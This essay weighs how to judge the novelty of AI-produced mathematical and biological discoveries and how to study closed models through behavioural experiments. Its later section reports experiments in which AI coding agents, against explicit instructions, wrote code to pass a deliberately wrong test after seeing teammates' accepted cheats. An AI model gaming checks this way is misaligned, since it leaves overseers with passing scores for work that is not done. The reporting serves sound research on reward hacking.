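The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions across more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom has not seen a paper that solves the problem, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

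In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to him, that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post. Olson accuses the model of passing off answers from the internet as its own, but Bloom wrote that GPT-5 "found references". If Bloom is right, the model did a useful literature search and people at OpenAI described it as a series of discoveries.

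A more instructive case came two months later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers, and wrote that to the best of their knowledge no human had solved it before. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within a few hours another user found a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. The paper shows that the problem had already been solved, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 arrived at its proof. The model may have recalled the argument or worked it out again.

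By January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

These figures give a rough idea of how often an "open" problem on such a list has an old solution. Someone who heard only that Gemini had settled one of the 13 should have put the chance that its solution was new at 4 in 13, or 31%. Suppose a literature search would find 90% of old solutions. If it finds nothing, the chance that the solution is new rises to

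4 ÷ (4 + 0.1 × 9) ≈ 82%.

The 90% figure is only an illustration, and a library search can't find an unpublished solution. Still, a good search can make a doubtful claim of novelty fairly strong, and outsiders can do the search themselves.

### How practice changed

After the mistake over Problem 333, Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. OpenAI also became more careful. On May 20, 2026, it announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company published the result with supporting remarks by outside mathematicians, including Bloom.

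Those remarks include some of the clearest expert judgments of an AI proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a human had written it. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "a really impressive piece of work". OpenAI chose the commentators, and Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving for a job at the company, so readers may want to discount the praise a little.

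Mathematicians' response to the proof is harder to discount. The proof uses tools from algebraic number theory. According to Quanta Magazine, no one had successfully applied them to the problem before. Within days, mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems. Four of them, including Bloom, used these techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture. If the method had been well known among specialists, they would probably have tried it on these problems years earlier. Most had also believed Erdős's conjecture was true, so a model that followed the prevailing opinion in its training data would have tried to prove it.

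In September 2026, AGMAI, an independent advisory group based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, after more than 600 mathematicians and others answered its survey. It recommends that AI companies search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them first, even if the model found them independently. For each result, companies should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. They should also report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. The recommended disclosures do not include training data, although the group objects to secrecy strongly enough to ask companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether.

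### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis states that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If true, this would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

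Checking a Lean proof takes more than running it, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also run. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified four things one day after the release:

1. The library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had written and vetted earlier, is correct.
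2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the library's statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Several independently written programs accept the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumptions. On November 25, a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a shorter version that passed the same kinds of checks. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

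All of this establishes that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. A proof copied from a forgotten thesis and translated into Lean would pass every check too. Judging the ideas requires people to understand them, and that work has only begun. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, and proves the estimates from published theorems. It does not yet prove the inequality, which it reduces to 13 further statements. The guide also lists the published results the Lean code relies on, so at least some of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. It will be hard to judge how original the rest is until mathematicians can explain the main inequality in their own terms.

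A complete proof of the hypothesis is unlikely to have existed somewhere obscure, because proving it would bring fame and a $1 million prize, so anyone with a proof had every reason to publish it. People announce proofs every year, and almost all are wrong, so a correct one could have gone unnoticed among them. But that would require every expert to have missed a correct proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics.

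An earlier failure by Claude also counts against the idea. In August 2026 Anthropic published a smaller result about the zeta function, which Claude had reached after it was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed. If the training data had contained a full proof, Claude might well have reproduced it then. This evidence is modest, because models often fail to recall a text that occurs only once in their training data, and that data may have changed by November.

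The larger uncertainty is how much Alpöge contributed. Alpöge, as quoted by Mowshowitz, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge is an expert in the field, so the early guidance may have included important ideas. The proof therefore supports an origin claim about a mathematician and a model working together. Dividing the credit between them would require the record of their exchanges, and the training data would help little.

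### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The method taught in school needs *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying the trick repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix gives

*M*(*n*) = 7 × *M*(*n*/2), and therefore *M*(*n*) = *n*^(log₂ 7) ≈ *n*^2.81,

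where *M*(*n*) is the number of multiplications. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2.

OpenAI has published a proof, found by an internal model, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. The method that reaches this exponent appeared in October 2026, and the argument that no method can do better followed on November 24. Outsiders quickly reworked the October result, and Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* before the month was over. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the November paper is 111 pages long and comes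 with a partial Lean proof.

As with the unit distance problem, the answer contradicted what most experts believed, so the model did not get it by repeating their opinion. An obscure source could explain the result only if someone had already refuted one of the main conjectures in the field and shared the refutation with almost no one.

OpenAI lists only itself as the author, so the paper does not show what its staff contributed, but one result gives a clue. On the way to the main theorem, the model proved a lower bound for the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. This was the first bound of its kind to grow faster than the length of the list, on a question open since the 1970s. In *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), Faisal reports that two outside mathematicians noticed this after publication and that nobody at OpenAI had. If so, it is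 very unlikely that the staff asked for the result or knowingly supplied it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October method for multiplying matrices was part of a much larger release. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems from many areas of mathematics and computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the success rate was about 9%, counting partial progress as success.

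People contributed much less to each of these results than Alpöge did to the Riemann proof. OpenAI says most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive reasoning service. At the advisory group's request, it also published the number of problems the model had attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

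Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and others depend on human checking. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on its construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A full Lean proof would have exposed the mistake, but no program can similarly certify that a result is new. After what happened with the Erdős problems, it would be surprising if none of the 372 problems had an old solution.

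The number of results matters more for open problems, which have no answer file, than for a benchmark, where a single leaked file can explain every correct answer. A forgotten paper that solves one problem in geometry doesn't help with another in algebra, so a critic who attributes all 372 results to old solutions must assume hundreds of separate coincidences. Even if old solutions were as common among these problems as among the 13 that Gemini settled, about 115 of the 372 results would be new.

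A company could still have collected answers privately, for instance from mathematicians' conversations with ChatGPT, since OpenAI trains on some of its users' chats. OpenAI began training this model on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, so the data could include drafts from that summer. A few solutions might have reached the model this way, but this is a poor explanation for hundreds, since the mathematicians would have recognized their own unpublished theorems and had reason to complain, as a researcher in biology did.

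### A CRISPR-like system in viral DNA

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its DNA layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool, in which short sequences repeat at regular intervals. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 genetic sequences, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, after a class of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Its function was still unknown in early October.

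Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the team there had been studying the same enzymes since 2022. The work was unpublished, but the team had shared it in chats with Claude. In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

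According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. But Anthropic says in its general account of its training data that it includes conversations from users who opted in. The claim about training is consistent with that account only if it refers to something narrower, such as the Copenhagen team's own conversations or the particular model that ran the search.

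Independent discovery is quite possible, because the pattern is in viral DNA that other biologists can search, and two groups looking for unusual repeats near the same kind of enzyme may well find the same ones. But in this case an unpublished earlier version existed, and its owners had typed at least part of it into the company's product. The critics' suspicion is therefore much more specific than the general worry that something similar might have been in the training data.

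A searchable record of the training data would answer only one of the open questions:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Anthropic train the model on the Copenhagen team's conversations? | A search of the training data |
| Did anyone in Anthropic's biology group read them? | Logs of who opened the conversations |
| How much did Anthropic's scientists steer the search? | The prompts and the agents' records |
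| Who found the pattern first? | Dated notes and drafts from both sides |
| Could the agents have found it without the team's work? | A repeat of the search with a model trained before the team shared anything |

If the search of the training data found nothing, it would rule out training as the way information from Copenhagen reached Claude, but not Mestre's preferred explanation, that people guided the agents' search. If it found the conversations, it would show that the model could have learned about the enzymes from them, but not that the agents used that knowledge. The repeat search would be better evidence on that point. Anthropic could let an outside assessor do both searches without publishing any user's conversations.

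### When the training data is needed

Mossel would require the full training data for every AI discovery. These cases suggest that the value of the data depends on how likely it is that somebody already had the answer.

Even before any search, it was very unlikely that the training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a search could only make it slightly less likely. It would be unreasonable to withhold credit for the proof until Anthropic publishes trillions of tokens of training data. The transcript, which Mossel also asks for, would be more useful because it could show which ideas were Alpöge's.

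A minor lemma is different because few people have looked for it, the same statement may exist under several names, and someone may have proved it in passing in a paper about something else. A literature search should come first, and it was enough to settle Problem 333. If the search finds nothing, the proof may still have come from an unpublished draft or private source, and only the developer can resolve that doubt. Mossel's demand for data is therefore most reasonable for small results and for fields where researchers keep findings private for years, as the Copenhagen team did.

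A model can also reason its way to a result that isn't new. GPT-5.2 was not the first to solve Problem 333, but it may have worked out the solution itself. The training data would help show whether it did. If the data contained neither the 1977 paper nor any other version of the proof, the model must have worked the proof out. Without the data, mathematicians can compare the model's proof with the one in the 1977 paper. If the methods differ, the model's proof would be hard to attribute to that paper.

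Checking Mossel's own examples of inflated discoveries did not require the training data either. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Mossel notes that two materials scientists later examined the crystals and showed that many were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.

### What one success implies about other problems

A correct proof shows that a model can solve at least one problem. Without knowing how many problems the model tried, one success is not enough to estimate how often it would solve others. Four larger efforts give some idea of that rate. The table takes its figures for the two Google DeepMind studies from Quanta Magazine and those for GPT-6 Astra from *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom.

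| System | Open problems tried | New results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind's agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, some partial | 9% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differ in difficulty. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open Erdős problems for being hard and interesting. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. Still, every system failed on at least 90% of its problems. GPT-6 Astra also solved 49 of the 50 physics calculations, so a model can solve nearly all new problems that known methods can solve and still fail on nearly all the problems that have defeated specialists.

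Success in one area of mathematics is also only weak evidence of ability in others. Quanta Magazine attributes the run of Erdős results partly to their subject matter, since most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. Results can also depend on how the request is worded. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

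A low success rate matters little when answers are easy to check. OpenAI can discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the proofs that Lean accepts. No such program can check what a viral enzyme does or whether a medical treatment will work, so a system that is right 9% of the time is of little use for those questions unless someone can identify its correct answers.

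## Studying a closed model as one studies an animal

Much research on language models concerns how they usually behave, rather than single results such as proofs and discoveries. For this kind of work, some researchers answer the objection about hidden training data with a comparison to biology. A biologist who catches a wild bird does not know which songs it heard as a chick, but can still play it recordings and measure how it responds. Outsiders could likewise experiment on a closed-data model without knowing what it was trained on.

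In *Machine behaviour*, the best-known statement of this idea, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a field that would study AI systems much as ethologists study animals. They were writing before ChatGPT and had trading programs, news feeds and driverless cars in mind. They noted that outsiders can often observe only the inputs and outputs of such systems because companies keep the code and training data secret. They wanted randomized experiments and other behavioral science methods to be central to the field, which they organized around four questions the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. The table applies these questions to birdsong and language models.

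| Question | A bird's song | A language model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers the song, and how does the bird produce it? | Which inputs trigger the behavior, and what computation produces it? |
| Development | How did this bird acquire the song? | Which training data and design choices led to the behavior? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird survive and breed? | Why do companies and users keep models that behave this way? |
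| Evolution | How did the song arise in the bird's ancestors? | Which earlier models and methods did the developers build on? |

The dispute over closed-data models involves two of these questions, mechanism (whether a model reasons or recalls) and development (whether it had seen similar material in training). Withholding the training data hinders the study of development far more than the study of mechanism.

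Rahwan and colleagues expected critics to object that studying behavior distracts from the training data. They agreed that no behavior can be fully separated from the data behind it, but replied that it is just as important to learn how behavior changes with its surroundings. That is a good reason to run experiments, but it doesn't answer the question of where a behavior came from. Their own list of research questions includes whether the training data, the algorithm or both are responsible for what a system does.

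### Describing behavior before explaining it

Microsoft researchers took a similar approach to GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023. They did not know what the training data contained, so they assumed the model might have seen every existing benchmark, and made up new tasks instead. In one, GPT-4 had to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for diagrams. The researchers then removed the horn from the code, altered the rest and asked the model to put the horn back, which it did. A model that had only memorized a drawing would probably have failed. But the researchers conceded their approach was informal. Many of the tasks were single demonstrations, and the model was an early version that the public could not use, so outsiders could not check how often it failed.

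Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argue that researchers should establish what models do before asking how or why. Few laboratories can afford to retrain a large model to find out what causes its behavior, but astronomers and biologists also study things they cannot make. Holtzman and colleagues define a behavior as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input. They measure how much the rule explains by how far it reduces uncertainty:

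information gained = *H*(output) − *H*(output, given the rule's prediction).

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula has no term for training, so a rule can predict a model's behavior well even if nobody knows how the model acquired that behavior.

Predicting a model's behavior does not by itself show which ability lies behind it. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) recommends psychology's experimental methods over its questionnaires, because a model's answers about itself change with the wording of the prompt. Before the test, the researcher works out how the model should behave if it has a certain ability and how it should behave if it doesn't. Controls then rule out other explanations for the expected behavior.

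Hagendorff and colleagues consider it an advantage that outsiders can use these methods on closed models, but they criticize many such studies for copying tests word for word from psychology papers that were probably in the models' training data. For example, GPT-3 showed some human decision-making biases that have largely disappeared in newer models. The newer models may reason better, or they may have learned the expected answers. Treating a model as an organism does not show which explanation is right, so researchers still need tests with new wording and new problems.

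More recent work extends the approach to agents. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends studying what agents do in practice through observation and planned interventions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that an engineer who knew everything about a model's architecture and training data might still be unable to predict how it will respond in different situations. If so, researchers would still need behavioral experiments even if the data were published.

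### What a randomized experiment identifies

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people drop more litter where others have already littered. The participants had different upbringings, which the psychologist can't reconstruct. But if a coin toss assigns each participant to a littered street or a clean one, the two groups will be alike on average in upbringing and everything else. Any difference in their behavior then comes from the street or from chance.

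The comparison can be cleaner with a language model because every participant can be a fresh copy of the same model. Let *p*(*T*, *c*) be the probability that a model with training *T* shows a certain behavior in condition *c*. The effect of changing the condition from 0 to 1 is

effect = *p*(*T*, 1) − *p*(*T*, 0).

*T* is the same in both terms. Researchers can estimate each term by running many copies of the model, without knowing anything about *T*.

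The size of the effect may still depend on *T*, so a model with different training may respond more strongly, more weakly or not at all. The experiment measures how this model responds, but not which part of its training caused the response.

### An experiment on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a large recent example. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

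The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each usually one working session of a model. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, sample size and predictions before running it. In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

Vaid does not describe randomly assigning agents to conditions, but the design hardly requires it. A typical condition used six fresh copies of a model on each of the same 14 problems, for a total of 84 agents. The conditions therefore matched in model and problem, apart from chance variation in what each copy wrote.

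In the result that Vaid emphasizes most, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures overstate how clean the comparison is because they come from live teams, whose members filled the record themselves. A problem that invites cheating would produce both a record with cheats in it and more cheating afterward. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by writing the record in advance. In one of them, only the number of accepted cheats in the record varied:

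| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating by 52 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Luna, 77 in GPT-4.1 and 41 in GPT-5.6 Terra. We can use Holtzman and colleagues' formula to calculate how much the record helps to predict GPT-4.1's behavior. If half the agents see no accepted cheat and half see one, 47.5% cheat overall, and the uncertainty about any one agent is 0.998 bits. Knowing what the agent saw reduces this to 0.510 bits on average, or by about half.

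Other experiments changed only the label. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown them also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations, that the accepted label may act as permission and that the record may supply code that passes the faulty test. The effect of the label supports the first, and the frequent copying of rejected cheats supports the second, so both probably contribute.

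None of the experiments varied the models' training, so they cannot show where the disposition came from. Vaid predicted that agents would respond to a group's approval as people do, because they learn from human text and developers train them to produce work that people prefer. But the numbers in the table could also arise if developers rewarded models for passing visible tests, or if the models learned from shared code that accepted solutions are worth copying. As in the dispute over the naming game, the training data could even include the studies of human conformity that Vaid's prediction is based on. The causal claim holds in all of these cases, because the copies that saw an accepted cheat and the copies that did not had the same training.

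It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. The number of agents makes the estimates for each model precise, but 16,129 of the 20,111 agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. A biologist who tested one cloned mouse line thousands of times would still learn little about other mice. Five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI and may share much of their training. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even Luna's behavior depended heavily on the task. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

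### Clever Hans and the limits of the comparison

Early in the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. Many experts believed it, because the horse succeeded even when its trainer was absent. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. The horse failed when it could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. It had been watching for slight changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping.

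The story is a warning about uncontrolled cues, but it also supports the organism reply. Pfungst changed the test conditions and showed that the horse wasn't calculating. He didn't need a record of everything the horse had experienced for this.

Critics of closed-data models worry about a different kind of cue. Clever Hans relied on a face that was present during the test, so Pfungst could hide it. A memorized solution is stored in the model's weights, so researchers can't remove it by changing the test's surroundings. They can only make it useless, by altering the problem or writing a new one. Unlike the horse, a language model may also have been trained on text about the subject before the test, including the experimenter's own papers.

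Outside cues affect models' behavior too. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Some difference in the code evidently had a large effect, but Vaid does not identify it. A study that used only the experimenters' cheats would have found much less copying.

Poor tests can hide an ability as well. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe early experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward. The experimenters had moved the reward in a container, and later work showed that the dogs were following the container. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models that fail at sums with large numbers because of how the software splits digits into tokens. Splitting the digits from right to left greatly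 improves accuracy on the same sums.

Biologists also know more about an animal's history than outsiders know about a closed-data model's. They can raise a songbird where it never hears its own species, and they know something of its evolutionary history from related birds. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues more generally that what a study can show about a machine's state depends partly on how that state arose. The nearest equivalent to controlled rearing is to train a model on chosen data, as in the studies that removed material from the training data and retrained. Safety researchers do something similar when they deliberately give a model a particular trait, and they call the result a "model organism". *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability methods find in such models depends strongly on how researchers trained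 them, so a finding about one may not apply to a commercial model with a different history.

Experiments on a closed model can also be hard to repeat, because a company may withdraw the model long before anyone notices a flaw in the original experiment. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced only in the helping scenes, and found that infants seemed to prefer the bouncing. The first group answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. This checking took 17 years and was possible because infants in 2024 were much like infants in 2007.

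### Versions, hidden software and missing information

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against using such models in research. It uses "closed model" more narrowly, for a system that runs on its developer's computers and returns only text. *Hosted model* is a clearer term here, because a model such as DeepSeek-V4 has closed data but downloadable weights. The paper identifies three problems with hosted models.

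Michaelov and colleagues call the first problem, which Mossel also raises, the versioning problem. Companies keep changing their products, so a result from March may not hold in June. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, the June 2023 versions differed in accuracy from the March ones by as much as 60%. Some products also adapt to the user's earlier conversations. Companies eventually withdraw old versions, and then nobody can repeat the experiments. A company could solve this by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable time and credibly assuring them that it has not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all this.

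The second problem is credit assignment. A hosted model is usually a language model inside other software, which may add hidden instructions to the prompt, search the web, call a calculator or block certain answers. The software also picks each word using the probabilities the model calculates. If such a system does well in arithmetic, the calculator may be responsible. An outsider can test the whole product but can't test the language model separately.

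The information restriction problem remains even if the other two are solved. Many tests require the probability a model assigns to a particular text, and hosted models don't generally provide it. Suppose a story says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model rates "leaves" as more probable than "water", even if its first choice would be "clothes". Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions. Misra and Mahowald's grammar experiment also requires these probabilities, so nobody could repeat it on a model that returns only text.

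Michaelov and colleagues sum up what each kind of model can be used for:

| Researcher's aim | Is a hosted model enough? | Are downloadable weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if versions are stable | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also isolate the language model | Yes |
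| Explain behavior from outputs | Only in principle, if the missing information is also available | Yes |
| Explain behavior from internal workings | No | Sometimes, but training data or code may also be necessary |

The first two rows cover existence claims, including most mathematical proofs. Michaelov and colleagues also accept studies of how hosted products affect their users and what harm the products can do, because those studies are about the product itself. For nearly everything else, they advise researchers to use downloadable models where possible. They tell reviewers that failing to deal with these problems is a valid reason to reject a paper.

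### Whether the standard is too strict

The warning about versions is sound when a researcher is measuring how a model scores on a test, but it is too strong for an experiment that compares two conditions. Suppose a company updates its model halfway through a study, and the update raises cheating by 20 points in every condition. A researcher who ran all the control agents first would find a false effect of 20 points. If the researcher ran the conditions in mixed order instead, each group would have the same share of old and new copies, and the update would not affect the difference between the groups. The result may not hold for next year's model, but it is still a valid finding about the system at the time of the study.

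Researchers can also reduce the problem by requesting a fixed version of each model and recording the settings, as Vaid did with OpenAI's models. This still relies on the company's word that the version does not change, which falls short of what Michaelov and colleagues ask. Vaid also found the effect in two small models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and anyone can repeat that part of the study as long as copies of the weights exist. An effect that appears in several versions and in models from several companies is unlikely to be an accident of one update.

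Hidden software affects what such an experiment measures more than whether the experiment is valid. Instructions that a company adds to every prompt are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. They could change its size, for example if they told the model to respect its colleagues' decisions. The experiment therefore measures an effect in the whole system, including the hidden software. A company deploying the agents needs to know that effect, though a scientist studying language models may want a result about the model alone.

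Michaelov and colleagues have a stronger case about comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5.5 might have refused to cheat because of its training, because of hidden instructions or because its settings suited the task. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain the difference, but also cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The models' ranking can evidently change with the version or the setting, and outsiders can't tell which caused the change.

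The table is too lenient in stating that downloadable weights are enough to measure and compare models, because a downloadable model's training data may still have included the test. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that unknown overlap can be a "substantial confound" and recommend models with published data where possible. When researchers offer a benchmark score as evidence of reasoning, this problem is often more serious than an unannounced update. A controlled experiment on a hosted model can support its conclusion better than an old benchmark run on a downloadable one.

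### What internal evidence could add

A model's behavior sometimes gives clues to how it works. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler version of the ARC puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When the models drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, versus about 90% for people. In the other cases, the models gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea behind the puzzle. This suggests that some correct answers came from shortcuts, although a model's stated rule isn't necessarily the one it used.

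More direct evidence would come from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a model is in some ways much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record its complete state at every step, repeat a run exactly, and damage a copy without harming the original. Such work has identified parts of language models called induction heads, which recognize a pattern in the prompt and continue it. They appear to produce much of in-context learning. If a part can continue unfamiliar patterns, that is evidence of a general procedure, whatever texts the model learned it from.

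Vaid tried a simple version of this method, called a *probe*, which places a model's activations on a scale set by its average activations in two known situations. Here, 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. That fits the idea that acceptance acts as permission, but the margins of error overlap. Llama is also far smaller than the commercial models, and Vaid could not run the probe on those because their developers do not give outsiders the activations. Michaelov and colleagues know of no hosted model that provides them.

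Developers could use such methods to test whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out. A company can search its own training data, so it could assemble one set of problems that the model had seen and another that it had not, and look for activations that distinguish recall from reasoning. It could then examine the activations behind a disputed answer, and disable the parts that seem responsible for recall to see whether the model still succeeds. This would test a claim about the answer's origin more directly than a search of the data, which shows only whether the model could have recalled the answer. The test would be difficult to apply to a long proof, because the model probably recalls some steps and works out others, and a signal found on short problems might not carry over to longer ones.

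Outsiders could not repeat the work on a hosted model, and would have to trust the company's choice of examples as well as its analysis. An independent assessor with access to the weights and the data could check both. With DeepSeek-V4, anyone with enough computing power can examine the activations, but no one outside the company can be certain which problems the model had never seen. Researchers can examine Olmo 3's training data as well as its activations, so they could develop the method there first. They would then have to test whether a signal that identifies recall in Olmo 3 also does so in a much larger model with different training.
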